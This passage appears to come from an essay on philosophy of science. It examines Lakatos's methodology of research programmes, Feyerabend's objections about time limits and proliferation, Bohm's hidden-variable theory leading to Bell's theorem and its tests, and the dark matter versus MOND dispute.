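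According to Lakatos, the hidden mistake was to assume that chemical methods can separate any two pure elements. Research on radioactivity removed this assumption. By 1913 Frederick Soddy had concluded that atoms of different weights can behave identically in chemical reactions, and he named such atoms isotopes. By 1920 Francis Aston, who used electric and magnetic fields to sort charged atoms by mass, had found chlorine atoms of about 35 and 37 units but none of 35.5. (Even Maxwell's two kinds of hydrogen exist. Harold Urey found the heavier one in 1931.) About 75.8 percent of chlorine atoms have a mass of 34.97 units and the other 24.2 percent have a mass of 36.97, so the average is

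0.758 × 34.97 + 0.242 × 36.97 ≈ 35.45.

This vindicated part of Prout's idea. The mass of each isotope is within about a tenth of a unit of a whole number, because atomic nuclei consist of protons and neutrons, which have nearly equal masses. But hydrogen is not the only ingredient, since the nucleus of the lighter chlorine isotope contains 18 neutrons as well as 17 protons, which are hydrogen nuclei. The masses are not exact multiples of hydrogen's either. Thirty-five hydrogen atoms have a mass of 35.27 units, almost 0.9 percent more than one atom of this isotope, because protons and neutrons lose energy, and therefore mass, when they bind together.

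### The parts of a research programme

Lakatos called a connected series of theories a research programme. Its hard core is the set of claims that its supporters decide to protect. For Prout's followers, this was the claim that all atoms are compounds of hydrogen. The protective belt around the core consists of auxiliary assumptions that supporters are willing to change, such as the assumption that a sample of chlorine is pure. Lakatos's negative heuristic is the rule that supporters should blame a failed prediction on the belt, not the core.

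The positive heuristic is a plan for developing the programme. Prout's followers planned to replace the chemical methods that had produced the contrary evidence with better ways to purify substances. Newton's work on the planets is a clearer example. According to Lakatos, Newton started with a single planet, treated as a point, moving round a fixed Sun. This model violated his own third law, which requires the planet to pull on the Sun too, so he let both move round their common centre of gravity. Then he added more planets, replaced the points with solid balls, and worked out how the planets pull on each other. No anomaly prompted these first changes. Newton knew that his early models were false and roughly how he would replace them, so he had no reason to give up his laws when one failed.

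Scientists could follow a plan of this kind for ever, so Lakatos needed a way to tell whether they were making progress. A new version of a programme is theoretically progressive if it predicts some fact that earlier knowledge made improbable or even ruled out. It is empirically progressive if experiments also confirm some of these predictions. Lakatos called a change progressive if it meets both conditions, and degenerating otherwise. He required new predictions at every step but only occasional confirmation, since a good programme's predictions may fail repeatedly before someone finds the auxiliary assumption causing the failures.

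On this standard, dividing Prout's unit by four was a degenerating change because it predicted nothing new. Crookes's theory of chemical sorting did make new predictions, but they failed, so it also counts as degenerating. Lakatos was suspicious even of changes that successfully predict new facts if the changes do not come from the programme's plan, since a patchwork of unrelated guesses can occasionally succeed.

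The early quantum theory of Niels Bohr, Lakatos's other main example, shows how a successful programme can decline. Bohr's theory of the atom appeared in 1913 and for about ten years led to one discovery after another, although it contradicted the accepted theory of electromagnetism. Then the repairs became arbitrary. For molecules of two atoms, the theory predicted a series of spectral lines at frequencies proportional to (m + 1)² − m², where m is 0, 1, 2 and so on. This gives 1, 3, 5, …, which did not fit the observations. Bohr's followers replaced m² with m(m + 1), so that the frequencies became proportional to

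(m + 1)(m + 2) − m(m + 1) = 2(m + 1),

or 2, 4, 6, …. The new formula fitted, but nothing in their theory explained why it should. Wave mechanics, which Louis de Broglie began in 1924, later explained repairs like this one. It also led to a new kind of experiment, in which Clinton Davisson and Lester Germer showed that a crystal diffracts electrons as though they were waves.

### How one programme replaces another

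In Lakatos's version of tenacity, scientists may protect the hard core of a programme while quickly discarding particular versions of the programme. An experiment can easily decide between two versions, because supporters of both agree on the core and usually on how to interpret the result. No experiment can overthrow the core this way. Lakatos wrote that "there is no falsification before the emergence of a better theory", and he thought that scientists have an objective reason to abandon a core only when a rival programme explains the old programme's past success and goes on to predict more.

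Rivals are therefore necessary, and scientists should develop them without waiting for a crisis. Lakatos described Kuhn's normal science as a research programme that has achieved a monopoly, and he thought science progresses better the sooner competition starts. He also wanted to protect new programmes for a while. If a young programme would count as progressive if its powerful rival did not exist, scientists should not drop it merely because it has not caught up.

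Feyerabend agreed with nearly all of this and presented "the Lakatos model" as the picture of science that should replace Kuhn's. But he declined to separate theories from programmes, partly because Lakatos had shown that even a simple refutation involves several theories. The separation is worth keeping, because chemists could reject the quarter-unit version of Prout's hypothesis as empty and still ask whether atoms have a common ingredient. If tenacity applied equally to every version, it would protect the empty repair as well as the fruitful idea.

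Lakatos concluded that chemists never had a rational reason to eliminate Prout's programme, but his own definitions suggest a less favourable judgement. He admitted that Crookes's theories predicted no new facts, and that the decisive step was a side-result of work in a distant programme. Soddy and his colleagues took that step while studying radioactivity. Without that outside help, Lakatos wrote, Prout's supporters never thought of building powerful centrifuges to separate elements. In the 1930s the physicist Jesse Beams used a centrifuge to partially separate chlorine's isotopes.

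Lakatos also simplified the history. He wrote in his main text that Prout knew about the anomalies and blamed impure samples, but conceded in a footnote that this was "rational reconstruction rather than actual history" and that Prout had denied there were any anomalies. Schindler partly defends the method in *Beyond footnotes*, arguing that Lakatos reasonably wanted a theory of science to explain as many historical choices as possible as rational, without claiming that it could explain them all. But the Prout case is still weak evidence for Lakatos's theory, because he rearranged the history to fit it.

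Prout's supporters had a better argument than the one Lakatos gave them. Many atomic weights are very close to whole numbers, even though chlorine's is not. In 1901 the physicist Robert Strutt calculated that the probability of so many weights falling this close to whole numbers by chance was no more than one in a thousand. This was a good reason to keep looking for an explanation, but not a good reason to believe that every atom consists of hydrogen.

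### Feyerabend's time-limit argument

If a programme can degenerate for decades and then recover, a scientist needs to know how long to wait. Feyerabend argued that Lakatos could not answer this question without undermining his own position.

Lakatos thought naive falsificationism was hasty because a theory needs time to show its strength, so he judged programmes only with hindsight. Feyerabend replied that such a standard has practical force only with a time limit. Without one, a supporter can always say that the decline is a temporary setback before a much longer period of progress. Feyerabend called the standard "vacuous" because nobody can show that it is time to judge.

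If Lakatos sets a time limit, a supporter of the programme can use Lakatos's own argument against him and ask, if it is reasonable to wait until the deadline, "why not wait a little longer?" A programme that scientists abandon after thirty years might have succeeded in the thirty-first, just as a theory they abandon after one failed test might have passed the next, so the deadline only delays a hasty decision.

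Feyerabend concluded that Lakatos could either stop appealing to standards that apply throughout the history of science or keep them as "a verbal ornament", a reminder of a time when people thought that a few simple rules could govern research. Feyerabend thought that Lakatos had chosen to keep them.

The examples show how hard it would be to set a deadline. Soddy named isotopes 98 years after Prout's paper, so any shorter limit would have ended the programme before anyone could explain its main anomaly. A 98-year limit would have let physicists work on Bohr's theory of the atom until 2011, although a better theory was available by the mid-1920s.

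Even hindsight does not always settle whether a programme was progressive or degenerating. In 1914 James Chadwick found that the electrons emitted by nuclei in beta decay have a continuous range of energies, so some energy seemed to be missing. Bohr was willing to give up the law that energy is conserved, but in 1930 Wolfgang Pauli suggested that an unseen particle, later named the neutrino, carried off the difference. His idea implied that the electrons' energies should have a sharp upper limit, and experiments supported this. Enrico Fermi then built a detailed theory on the idea. It at first conflicted with the best available measurements, but these came from a radioactive substance that later turned out to be a special case. A physicist in 1936 had little chance of judging Fermi's programme by Lakatos's standard, since Lakatos himself could not do so decades later. In 1970 he wrote that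 it was "very doubtful" whether the programme had been progressive or degenerating between 1936 and 1950, and that even the verdict after 1950 was not entirely clear.

Feyerabend's argument shows that Lakatos's standard could not fix the day on which a scientist must leave a programme, but it doesn't show that the standard is empty. Removing one grain of sand never seems to turn a heap into something else, yet a heap is different from a single grain. Similarly, one more year of waiting may never be clearly unreasonable, but a programme with fifty years of failed predictions is in a worse state than one with five. A standard can rank the two programmes without setting a date for leaving either.

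### Appraisal without advice

Kuhn made a similar complaint, that Lakatos had told scientists nothing unless he gave criteria they could use at the time. Lakatos answered that he had given criteria, but only for appraising theories that already exist. In a paper reprinted in *Methodology of Scientific Research Programmes*, he recalled that philosophers had once hoped to provide "a mechanical book of rules for solving problems" but had since given up this hope. Scientists can use his rules to judge how a programme has done so far, but they must decide for themselves what to work on next.

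Lakatos allowed that even "pigheadedness" can be rational, because a programme that has fallen badly behind may still recover. But he insisted that the scores of the rival sides "must be recorded and publicly displayed at all times". A scientist may stay with a degenerating programme after a rival has overtaken it, as long as he admits that its record is poor and that he is taking a risk. Lakatos added that other people need not support such a scientist. He thought journal editors should refuse papers that merely repeat the old position or explain away contrary evidence with verbal adjustments, and research foundations should refuse money, so the scientist would have to persist mostly in private.

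Feyerabend thought that a methodology that lets scientists stay with any programme for as long as they like amounts to "anything goes", so he dedicated *Against Method* to Lakatos as a "fellow-anarchist". But Lakatos's rule about the public record does limit what scientists may claim for a programme, though not how long they may work on it. A chemist who divided Prout's unit by four could not have claimed the better fit as a success, because the record would have shown that he had made the theory compatible with almost any measurement. Critics can make this objection without waiting for a deadline.

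It is harder to accept that Lakatos gave no advice. A doctor can appraise without advising by telling a patient that an operation succeeds one time in ten and leaving the choice to the patient. But telling editors to reject papers and foundations to withhold money is giving advice, even if the scientists themselves receive none. *Lakatos, Reason and History* quotes a passage in which Lakatos describes philosophy of science as "a watchdog of scientific standards" that tries to overrule the excuses of degenerating programmes, which goes beyond appraising them.

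Lakatos's advice to editors also conflicts with his demand for a public record. If journals reject the papers of a declining programme, its supporters have nowhere to report their new predictions and failures, and other scientists cannot see whether it has begun to recover. A strict editor might have rejected Crookes's proposals of the 1880s, since Prout's hypothesis had been in difficulty for decades and Crookes's theory of sorting was wrong. But the proposals also contained the idea that an atomic weight may be an average, and in 1888 Crookes suggested that the solution required a new boundary between physics and chemistry. Editors can enforce honest reporting without banning unpopular programmes, for example by asking authors to state which results they predicted in advance, which assumptions they changed afterwards, and what would count as a failure next time.

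### Musgrave's advice to the community

Other philosophers disagreed about whether a methodology should advise scientists. According to the paper *Musgrave's "Appraisals and Advice"*, John Worrall agreed with Lakatos that it should not, while Musgrave tried to prove deductively that it should. In *Method or Madness?*, Musgrave (1976) asked whether Lakatos's methodology could be rescued from Feyerabend's anarchism. He proposed directing its advice at the scientific community instead of the individual. The community should put most of its effort into progressive programmes, he argued, but one scientist who stays with a degenerating programme does nothing irrational.

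This answers the time-limit argument better than Lakatos's own reply, because a community can reduce its support gradually. An individual with one career must usually either stay or leave, but a research council can move a tenth of its budget, watch what happens and move it back. The council can also answer the question "why not wait a little longer?", since each further year of support uses money and people that another programme could have used.

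Suppose, for example, that a funder halves its support for a programme after every ten years without a confirmed new prediction. If the funder had started in 1860, when Stas gave his verdict on Prout's hypothesis, the programme would still have had about 3 percent of its original support in 1910. That would have been enough to keep a few chemists at work and to let the funder expand the programme again after the discovery of isotopes. Halving every five years would have left only about 0.1 percent. Choosing ten years rather than five is as arbitrary as choosing a deadline, so Feyerabend's objection still applies. But a mistake about the rate does less damage than a mistake about a deadline, provided that some people keep the necessary skills and the funder is willing to reverse its cuts.

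Musgrave's proposal doesn't specify how many scientists should work on a declining programme, or which ones. A rule for the community is also of little use to a researcher deciding whether to leave, because it permits either choice. If everyone leaves, the community has broken the rule although no individual has. Only people who can influence how many scientists work on the programme, such as funders and heads of laboratories, can follow the rule directly.

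They also need a fair way to count a programme's successes, and Lakatos's own examples show that this is difficult. Bohr's theory of 1913 implied a formula for the spectral lines of hydrogen that Johann Balmer had published in 1885. Lakatos argued that Bohr's new prediction was a different one, a pattern in the energies of electrons, and that scientists could recognise it as a new fact only after his programme had succeeded. On this view, whether Bohr had a success in 1913 depends partly on what happened in the following decade. A funder who has to decide now would do better to use a simpler test, and count a result as a success only if the programme's supporters stated it before anyone observed it. Bohr would have had one fewer success at the start under this test, but he soon had others.

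Resources can distort the score, as they can Gillies's comparison of the evidence. Lakatos conceded that a brilliant group of scholars might succeed in advancing "any fantastic programme" if a rich society paid for a few well-planned tests. A small group with one confirmed prediction may therefore deserve more support than a large group with three.

With these changes, the replies leave a usable rule for people who divide money and posts among programmes. They should gradually move support towards the programmes that predict more for the effort spent, and keep a small reserve for those that have fallen behind. The rule for individual scientists is weaker. They may keep working on a troubled programme without accepting it as true, but they must report its failures and not present a repair as a discovery. In 1886, Crookes and a chemist who had given up on Prout's hypothesis could both have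 met these conditions, and neither could have learned from Lakatos which of them was making better use of his time.

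## Hidden variables in quantum mechanics: a rival that led to a new test

Under Lakatos's scoring, David Bohm's 1952 theory would have earned little credit, because it made no predictions beyond those of quantum mechanics. Yet it led the physicist John Bell to a theorem in 1964, which led experimenters to a test nobody had thought of before. It was also the rival theory Feyerabend knew best, since he was Bohm's colleague in Bristol while developing his case for proliferation.

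### Von Neumann's proof and Bohm's counterexample

Quantum mechanics usually gives only the probabilities of measurement results. Physicists describe a particle by a wave function ψ, and the chance of finding it at a given place is proportional to |ψ|² there. Two particles with the same wave function can turn up in different places, and on the standard view nothing about them beforehand explains the difference. A hidden-variable theory adds quantities that explain it. If the theory is deterministic, these quantities fix every result in advance.

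In 1932 the mathematician John von Neumann published a proof that seemed to rule out hidden variables. He considered hypothetical states in which every measurable quantity has a definite value, and assumed that the value of a sum of two quantities is the sum of their values. Averages in quantum mechanics obey this rule, but an electron's spin shows why definite values cannot. In suitable units, the spin along either the x or the y direction is always +1 or −1. Measuring the sum of the two always gives +√2 or −√2. But two values that are each +1 or −1 can only add up to 2, 0 or −2, so no state can meet von Neumann's conditions.

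The proof's weak point is its assumption about sums. Each of the three measurements needs its own arrangement of the apparatus, so the third result need not equal the sum of the results that the other two would have given. The German mathematician and philosopher Grete Hermann pointed out this flaw in 1935, but most physicists continued to accept the proof for another thirty years. Bell (1966), in *On the Problem of Hidden Variables in Quantum Mechanics*, persuaded them that the assumption was unreasonable.

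Bohm had already produced a working counterexample. He kept the wave function and the equation that governs it, and added a definite position for each particle. If the wave function is written as ψ = R exp(iφ), where R and φ are real, a particle of mass m moves with velocity

v = (ħ/m)∇φ,

where ħ is Planck's constant divided by 2π and ∇φ measures how steeply φ changes from place to place. If the positions of many particles match |ψ|² at the start, this rule keeps them matching it at all later times. Every measurement ends with something in a definite position, such as a pointer or a mark on a screen, so Bohm's theory gives the same statistics as quantum mechanics. The randomness comes from ignorance of where each particle started.

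When two particles share a wave function, φ depends on both positions. The particles are entangled if their wave function does not split into a separate part for each. The velocity of one then depends on where the other is at that moment, however far away. Physicists call a theory with this feature nonlocal.

### Bohm, Feyerabend and the charge of dogmatism

Van Strien reports in *Pluralism and Anarchism in Quantum Physics* that many physicists ignored Bohm's theory because it made no new predictions. Louis de Broglie had proposed something similar in the 1920s and dropped it after criticism. Wolfgang Pauli, Werner Heisenberg and Einstein all objected to Bohm's theory, and Léon Rosenfeld, who worked with Niels Bohr in Copenhagen, asked the journal *Nature* not to publish one of Bohm's papers. Historians disagree about how much politics affected the theory's reception. Princeton had suspended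 Bohm over his former links with the Communist Party, and he was working in Brazil when the theory appeared.

Feyerabend heard of the theory from Bohr at a summer school in Denmark in 1951. In *Feyerabend's Formative Years*, Collodel and Oberheim print his recollection of what happened after Bohr left the room. Bohr's followers tried to answer Bohm's arguments, and when they failed, they said, "But von Neumann has proved …", and the discussion ended. Feyerabend doubted that any of them could have explained the proof. He struggled with the proof too. In 1956 he claimed to have refuted it, in 1957 he accepted it as valid, and in 1962 he credited Bohm with the refutation.

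At a 1957 symposium in Bristol, Rosenfeld argued that a physical theory generally has only one possible interpretation, and that all the evidence counted against Bohm "with merciless definiteness". Even some physicists who disliked Bohm's theory thought Rosenfeld had no right to exclude it. Bohm took a post in Bristol a few months later, and van Strien argues that Bohm's conversations with Feyerabend there strongly influenced Feyerabend's pluralism. In a 1961 letter to Kuhn, Feyerabend followed Bohm in applying the idea of hidden anomalies to quantum theory. He argued that physicists who refused to consider alternatives because no anomalies had appeared were reasoning in a circle.

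Feyerabend later recalled that Kuhn had "criticized Bohm for disturbing the uniformity of the contemporary quantum theory". The complaint fits Kuhn's argument that commitment to one paradigm speeds up research, but Feyerabend's recollection is the only evidence that Kuhn made it.

The philosopher Norwood Russell Hanson had a better objection, that physicists would be foolish to give up a theory that worked for one that existed only in outline. He wrote in 1959 that the standard view had no working alternative, and added, "Ask your nearest synchrotron operator." Feyerabend replied that Copernicus was right to keep the ancient idea of a moving Earth even though it was less detailed than Ptolemy's system. Both men could be right, since Hanson was discussing which theory to accept and Feyerabend which theories to pursue.

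### Second thoughts about Bohr

Bohr held that physicists must describe every experiment in classical terms such as position and momentum, even though no experiment allows them to apply both terms precisely at once. He called this relation complementarity. In 1958 Feyerabend called Bohr's insistence on classical terms a "defeatist attitude", arguing that Bohr underestimated people's ability to invent new concepts. As Oriti (2022) points out in *Tightrope-walking rationality in action*, Feyerabend did not object to complementarity as a guide to research, but he called it dogmatic to require every future theory to conform to it. He also had reservations about Bohm, whose physical ideas he called "sorely needed" but whose philosophy he called traditional.

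Van Strien shows that Feyerabend's criticism of Bohr softened gradually. By 1962 Feyerabend accepted that physicists had adopted the uncertainty principle for physical reasons, not because of a mistaken philosophy. In 1965 the physicist Carl Friedrich von Weizsäcker described to him step by step how quantum theory had developed, and Feyerabend then found his own plea for alternatives "thin and insubstantial". In a paper published in 1968 and 1969 he defended Bohr against Popper, arguing that Bohr had tried to describe what happens inside atoms and that experiments had refuted each attempt. He still wanted rival theories, but now thought the best situation was "a hundred shabby flowers plus an exquisite blossom", with Bohr's view as the blossom.

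Feyerabend was right to withdraw the charge that Bohr had been a dogmatist, but this did not weaken the case for developing rivals. Even if Bohr had excellent reasons for his view, other physicists could still learn something from Bohm. By 1965 Bell's theorem had provided good evidence of this, but few people had noticed. The theorem received fewer than a dozen citations in its first six years, according to the American Physical Society article *John Stewart Bell Quietly Rings in New Era of Quantum Theory*.

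### Bell's theorem

Bohm's papers convinced Bell that von Neumann's proof must contain a mistake. He found it and suggested that physicists examine a more interesting assumption, that distant systems are independent of one another. Bohm's theory violates this assumption, and Bell asked whether every hidden-variable theory that agrees with quantum mechanics must also violate it.

In 1935, Einstein, Boris Podolsky and Nathan Rosen argued that quantum mechanics is incomplete. The theory predicts that two particles that have interacted can give perfectly matched results when measured far apart. They reasoned that if measuring one particle cannot affect the other, something must have fixed both results beforehand, and the wave function doesn't include it. Ordinary objects behave this way. If someone separates a pair of gloves into two boxes, the contents of each are fixed before either is opened,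 so finding the left glove in one reveals that the right glove is in the other.

Bell proved that no explanation of this kind can reproduce all the predictions of quantum mechanics. Experimenters mostly use a version of his result from a 1969 paper by John Clauser, Michael Horne, Abner Shimony and Richard Holt, called CHSH after their initials.

1. A source sends one photon of each pair to Alice and the other to Bob. Alice sets her polariser at angle a or a′, and Bob sets his at b or b′. Each measurement gives +1 or −1.
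2. Suppose that local hidden variables fix the results. Each pair then carries values A and A′ for Alice's two settings, which do not depend on what Bob does, and values B and B′ for Bob's settings, which do not depend on what Alice does.
3. For each pair, AB + AB′ + A′B − A′B′ = A(B + B′) + A′(B − B′). Since B and B′ are each +1 or −1, one bracket is zero and the other is +2 or −2. The total is therefore always +2 or −2.
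4. Nobody can measure all four products on one pair, but Alice and Bob can average each product over many pairs. Let E(a, b) be the average of AB, and let S = E(a, b) + E(a, b′) + E(a′, b) − E(a′, b′). If the choice of settings is independent of the hidden variables, then |S| ≤ 2.

For suitably entangled photons, quantum mechanics gives E = cos 2θ, where θ is the angle between the two polarisers. Let a = 0°, a′ = 45°, b = 22.5° and b′ = −22.5°. In the first three combinations the polarisers are 22.5° apart, so E = cos 45° ≈ 0.707. In the last they are 67.5° apart, so E = cos 135° ≈ −0.707. Therefore

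S = 3 × 0.707 + 0.707 = 2√2 ≈ 2.83,

which is also the largest value that quantum mechanics allows.

The choice of angles is essential. In 1950 Chien-Shiung Wu and Irving Shaknov measured how the polarisations of paired photons are related, but they compared only parallel and perpendicular arrangements, where a local theory can match quantum mechanics. Before Bell, nobody had a reason to study the angles in between.

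### From Berkeley to Delft

Clauser hoped to refute quantum mechanics. In 1972, at Berkeley, he and Stuart Freedman ran the first test, and the result agreed with quantum mechanics. Bell (1976), in *Einstein-Podolsky-Rosen Experiments*, praised the "courageous experimenters" who were "putting philosophy to experimental test".

In 1982 Alain Aspect's group near Paris measured S = 2.697 ± 0.015, where quantum mechanics predicted 2.70 after allowing for imperfections in the apparatus. In a second experiment that year, the group changed the settings about every 10 nanoseconds. Light needed 40 nanoseconds to cross the 12 metres between the polarisers, so no signal at the speed of light could carry the latest setting on one side to the photon on the other in time. The group used a form of the inequality in which a local theory allows at most 0, and measured 0.101 ± 0.020.

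Two loopholes remained. The detectors missed most of the photons, so the ones they caught might not have been typical, and Aspect's switching was regular enough to be predictable. In 2015 three groups closed both loopholes in single experiments. A group in Delft entangled electrons in two diamonds 1.3 kilometres apart and found S = 2.42 ± 0.20 in 245 trials. If a local theory were true, the chance of a result at least this strong would be at most 3.9 percent. Groups in Vienna and in Boulder, Colorado, used photons and obtained much stronger statistical evidence. In Vienna the corresponding chance was less than one in 10³⁰. A sceptic can still suppose that the hidden variables were correlated with the choice of settings, but would have to explain why the correlation arose under several different methods of choosing them.

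### What Bohm's theory contributed

These experiments refuted all local hidden-variable theories, which *The 1964 paper of John Bell* (2024) describes as Bell's target. They did not refute Bohm's theory, which is nonlocal and, like quantum mechanics, predicts 2.83. In Feyerabend's account of Brownian motion, the success of a rival counts against the accepted theory, but here the rival led to a severe test that quantum mechanics passed. Proliferation was still worthwhile, because the result will constrain any successor to quantum mechanics.

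They disagree about exactly what they learned. Maudlin (2014), in *What Bell Did*, concludes that any world with these results must be nonlocal, whether or not there are hidden variables. The physicist Reinhard Werner replied that the argument also assumes a classical way of describing states, which physicists could give up instead of locality. Both accept that nobody can use entangled particles to send a message faster than light.

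One might object that Bell needed only a good question, not a rival theory that someone held tenaciously. The proof of the inequality uses none of Bohm's equations, and Einstein and his colleagues had raised that question in 1935. Bell's spin version of their thought experiment also came from work that began with a textbook Bohm wrote before he broke with the standard view.

But physicists had known the 1935 argument for 29 years without finding the inequality. While they believed von Neumann, they had little reason to ask what hidden variables would have to be like. Bohm's theory showed that hidden variables were possible, and because Bohm had written down its equations, Bell could see exactly where it was nonlocal. A vague suggestion that quantum mechanics might be incomplete would not have shown him that. The case therefore supports inventing rivals before a theory is in trouble. It does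 not support the strong thesis that a rival was the only route, because a clever enough reader of the 1935 paper could have found the same proof.

The objection is stronger against tenacity. Bell didn't have to believe Bohm's theory to learn from it, and by the late 1960s Bohm had moved on to a different approach. Someone had to develop the idea further than de Broglie had in the 1920s so that others could study it, but that didn't require defending it for decades.

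Bohm had expected his 1952 theory to be useful in another way. He regarded it as a starting point and hoped that later versions would make new predictions. In 1966 he and Jeffrey Bub published one that did, and they argued that even hidden-variable theories nobody seriously believes are worth studying because they suggest tests of the basic postulates of quantum mechanics. Their theory allowed departures from quantum mechanics when one measurement follows another very quickly. Costas Papaliolios looked for these departures in 1967 by passing light through closely stacked polarisers, and found none. A funder would have had trouble foreseeing that the version designed to produce a test would soon fail it, while the 1952 version, which predicted nothing new, would lead to Bell's theorem.

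### Many interpretations, one set of predictions

The historian David Kaiser told the science journalist Garisto that philosophically inclined physicists are now included in the field's discussions, as they were not in Bohm's day. They have not agreed on an interpretation of quantum mechanics. *Notes on Crowther and the "Interpretation" of Quantum Mechanics* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2025) summarises several polls. In a 2016 survey that drew 149 replies from physicists at eight universities, 39 percent preferred the Copenhagen interpretation, the family of views associated with Bohr and Heisenberg, and 36 percent had no preference. Another 6 percent chose the many-worlds interpretation, in which every possible result occurs in some branch of reality, and only 2 percent chose Bohm's theory.

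Other polls give very different figures. At a conference in Bielefeld on quantum theory without observers, 63 percent of respondents favoured Bohm's approach and 4 percent Copenhagen. Of the 30 people who answered the question in a poll published in 2025, 60 percent favoured Copenhagen, 23 percent Bohm and 7 percent many worlds. Sienicki and Sienicki conclude that the results depend heavily on who takes part and show no sign of converging.

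This variety is only partly what Feyerabend wanted. He asked physicists to develop alternatives, and a physicist who endorses the many-worlds interpretation but calculates in the same way as everyone else has not developed one. In 1962 he wrote that only a new theory, not another interpretation of the existing one, could settle the dispute over foundations.

### Quantum gravity

Physicists trying to combine quantum mechanics with general relativity have many rival theories but almost no experiments to decide between them. The effects they expect are strongest at distances of about 10⁻³⁵ metres, far too small for any accelerator to probe. Oriti (2017), in *No alternative to proliferation*, argues from his own work in this field that proliferation matters more when tests are scarce. Scientists then have to judge theories by other signs of promise, which they can do properly only by comparing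 well-developed alternatives. Oriti accepts tenacity as the natural balance to proliferation but thinks that tenacity alone leads to dogmatism.

Oriti mainly criticizes an argument that the philosopher Richard Dawid used to support string theory, a leading candidate for a theory of quantum gravity. Dawid argued that a theory is more likely to be true if scientists find no alternative to it. Oriti replies that alternatives always exist, some less developed or less popular, and that people can make a theory look unique by setting conditions its rivals don't meet. A lack of rivals is also weak evidence when few people have looked for them, as in 1957, when Rosenfeld could have made the same argument for Bohr's view.

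Bell's theorem supports Oriti up to a point, since a rival with no new predictions still led to a test. But Clauser and Freedman could do their experiment in an ordinary laboratory, and nobody knows whether quantum gravity has an equivalent experiment. Without experiments to eliminate them, rivals may accumulate. Oriti therefore suggests that the community should favour work that brings a theory closer to observation and penalise theories that still make no contact with observation after a long enough time, though he does not specify how long. In 1963 Bohm's theory was eleven years old and had produced no new prediction, so a strict judge might have penalised it a year before Bell published his theorem.

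## Dark matter and modified gravity: the rule applied to a live dispute

Feyerabend usually took his examples from disputes that scientists had already settled. The astrophysicist Merritt applied Feyerabend's schema for indirect refutation to one that is still open. Galaxies rotate faster than the gravity of their visible matter should allow. Most cosmologists conclude that galaxies contain a lot of unseen matter, while a minority conclude that Newton's laws fail when accelerations are very small. Merritt argues that Feyerabend's rule favours the minority.

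### Two explanations of the same speeds

In Newton's theory, a star circling a central mass M at distance r moves at speed v = √(GM/r), where G is the gravitational constant. Beyond the bright part of a galaxy, speeds should therefore fall with distance, as they do among the planets. Astronomers found instead that the stars' speeds level off. The standard cosmological model explains this with dark matter, which gives off no light and makes up about 27 percent of the mass and energy in the universe. For each galaxy, cosmologists work out what arrangement of dark matter would produce the observed speeds.

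In 1983 the Israeli physicist Mordehai Milgrom proposed modified Newtonian dynamics, or MOND, which needs no dark matter in galaxies. It introduces a new constant, an acceleration a₀ ≈ 1.2 × 10⁻¹⁰ m/s², about eighty billion times weaker than gravity at the Earth's surface. When the Newtonian acceleration g_N is far below a₀, the actual acceleration is g = √(g_N a₀).

1. Far from the centre of a galaxy of mass M, g_N = GM/r², so g = √(GMa₀)/r.
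2. A circular orbit requires g = v²/r.
3. Setting the two equal removes r and gives v⁴ = GMa₀.

A galaxy with 6 × 10¹⁰ solar masses of stars and gas has a mass of 1.19 × 10⁴¹ kilograms, so

v = (6.67 × 10⁻¹¹ × 1.19 × 10⁴¹ × 1.2 × 10⁻¹⁰)^(1/4) ≈ 1.76 × 10⁵ m/s,

or 176 kilometres per second, however far out the star is. Newton's law with the same visible matter gives only 88 kilometres per second at 110,000 light years from the centre.

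Milgrom chose his formula to make the speeds level off, so the levelling off alone gives it little support. But the formula implies that a galaxy needs sixteen times the mass to rotate twice as fast, and it lets astronomers calculate the speeds throughout a galaxy from its visible matter. They have confirmed such calculations for dozens of galaxies. In *A Quality Framework for Testing Gravity with Wide Binaries* (2026), even Cookson, Banik and colleagues, who argue against MOND, credit it with "unparalleled predictive success" for disc galaxies.

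Observations of galaxies cannot easily settle the dispute. To test a law of gravity in a galaxy, astronomers need to know how much mass it contains, but to find the total mass they have to assume a law of gravity. The philosopher William Vanderburgh called this the "dark matter double bind", in work summarised by Yetman (2023) in *Annotated bibliography*.

### Detectors that find nothing

If dark matter consists of particles, they are passing through every laboratory on Earth. If each particle were about forty times as heavy as a proton, about 180,000 would cross every square centimetre each second at the density many experimenters assume. Physicists have been looking since the 1980s for their rare collisions with ordinary atoms.

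LZ, one of the most sensitive detectors, holds 10 tonnes of xenon deep underground in South Dakota (*Construction and Science of SURF*, 2026). Its results limit the cross section, the effective target area that a proton or neutron presents to a dark particle. For particles of the mass just mentioned, the LZ team has excluded cross sections above 2.2 × 10⁻⁴⁸ square centimetres, a limit about 10²² times smaller than the area of a proton. *Dark Matter Search with the DEAP-3600 Detector* (2026) gives a much weaker limit of 3.4 × 10⁻⁴⁵ square centimetres for particles about a hundred times as heavy as a proton, but it provides an independent check because the detector uses argon.

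Kahlhoefer, von Krosigk and colleagues (2026), in *Hunting dark matter*, conclude that nobody has convincingly detected dark matter. For more than two decades the DAMA/LIBRA experiment has reported a signal that rises and falls with the seasons, as a dark matter signal might if the Earth's speed through the dark matter changed as it orbited the Sun. Under most of the usual assumptions, however, the signal conflicts with the results of many other experiments.

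In Merritt's application of the schema, T is the standard model, F is the claim that dark particles are passing through the detector, and F′ is the claim that they are not. The standard model doesn't fix the particles' cross section, so its supporters can always suppose that the value is below the latest limit. Detectors will also soon pick up so many neutrinos that a dark matter signal would be hard to recognise. The failure to detect the particles is therefore an open anomaly. Merritt thinks it becomes a refutation because MOND gives no reason to expect the particles and has made successful predictions of its own. He concedes that the absence of a signal isn't enough by itself, since MOND doesn't postulate unicorns either and nobody would count the failure to find them in its favour.

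The comparison with Brownian motion is imperfect. Feyerabend thought no instrument could distinguish F from F′, but here a clear detection would, and only a failure to detect anything is ambiguous. Failures also refute particular versions of the standard model. According to Allzén (2024), in *Dark Matter*, more than thirty years of searches have ruled out many of the most promising candidates. Kahlhoefer and colleagues still consider it possible that dark matter consists of black holes from the early universe rather than new particles.

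We can roughly estimate how much the failure to detect dark matter should count against the standard model. Suppose that half of the plausible kinds of dark matter would have escaped every search so far. Finding nothing is then twice as likely if MOND is true as if the standard model is. Someone who gave the standard model odds of 20 to 1 over MOND should lower them to 10 to 1, which meaningfully weakens the case for the standard model but is far from refuting it.

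### Missing companions and missing friction

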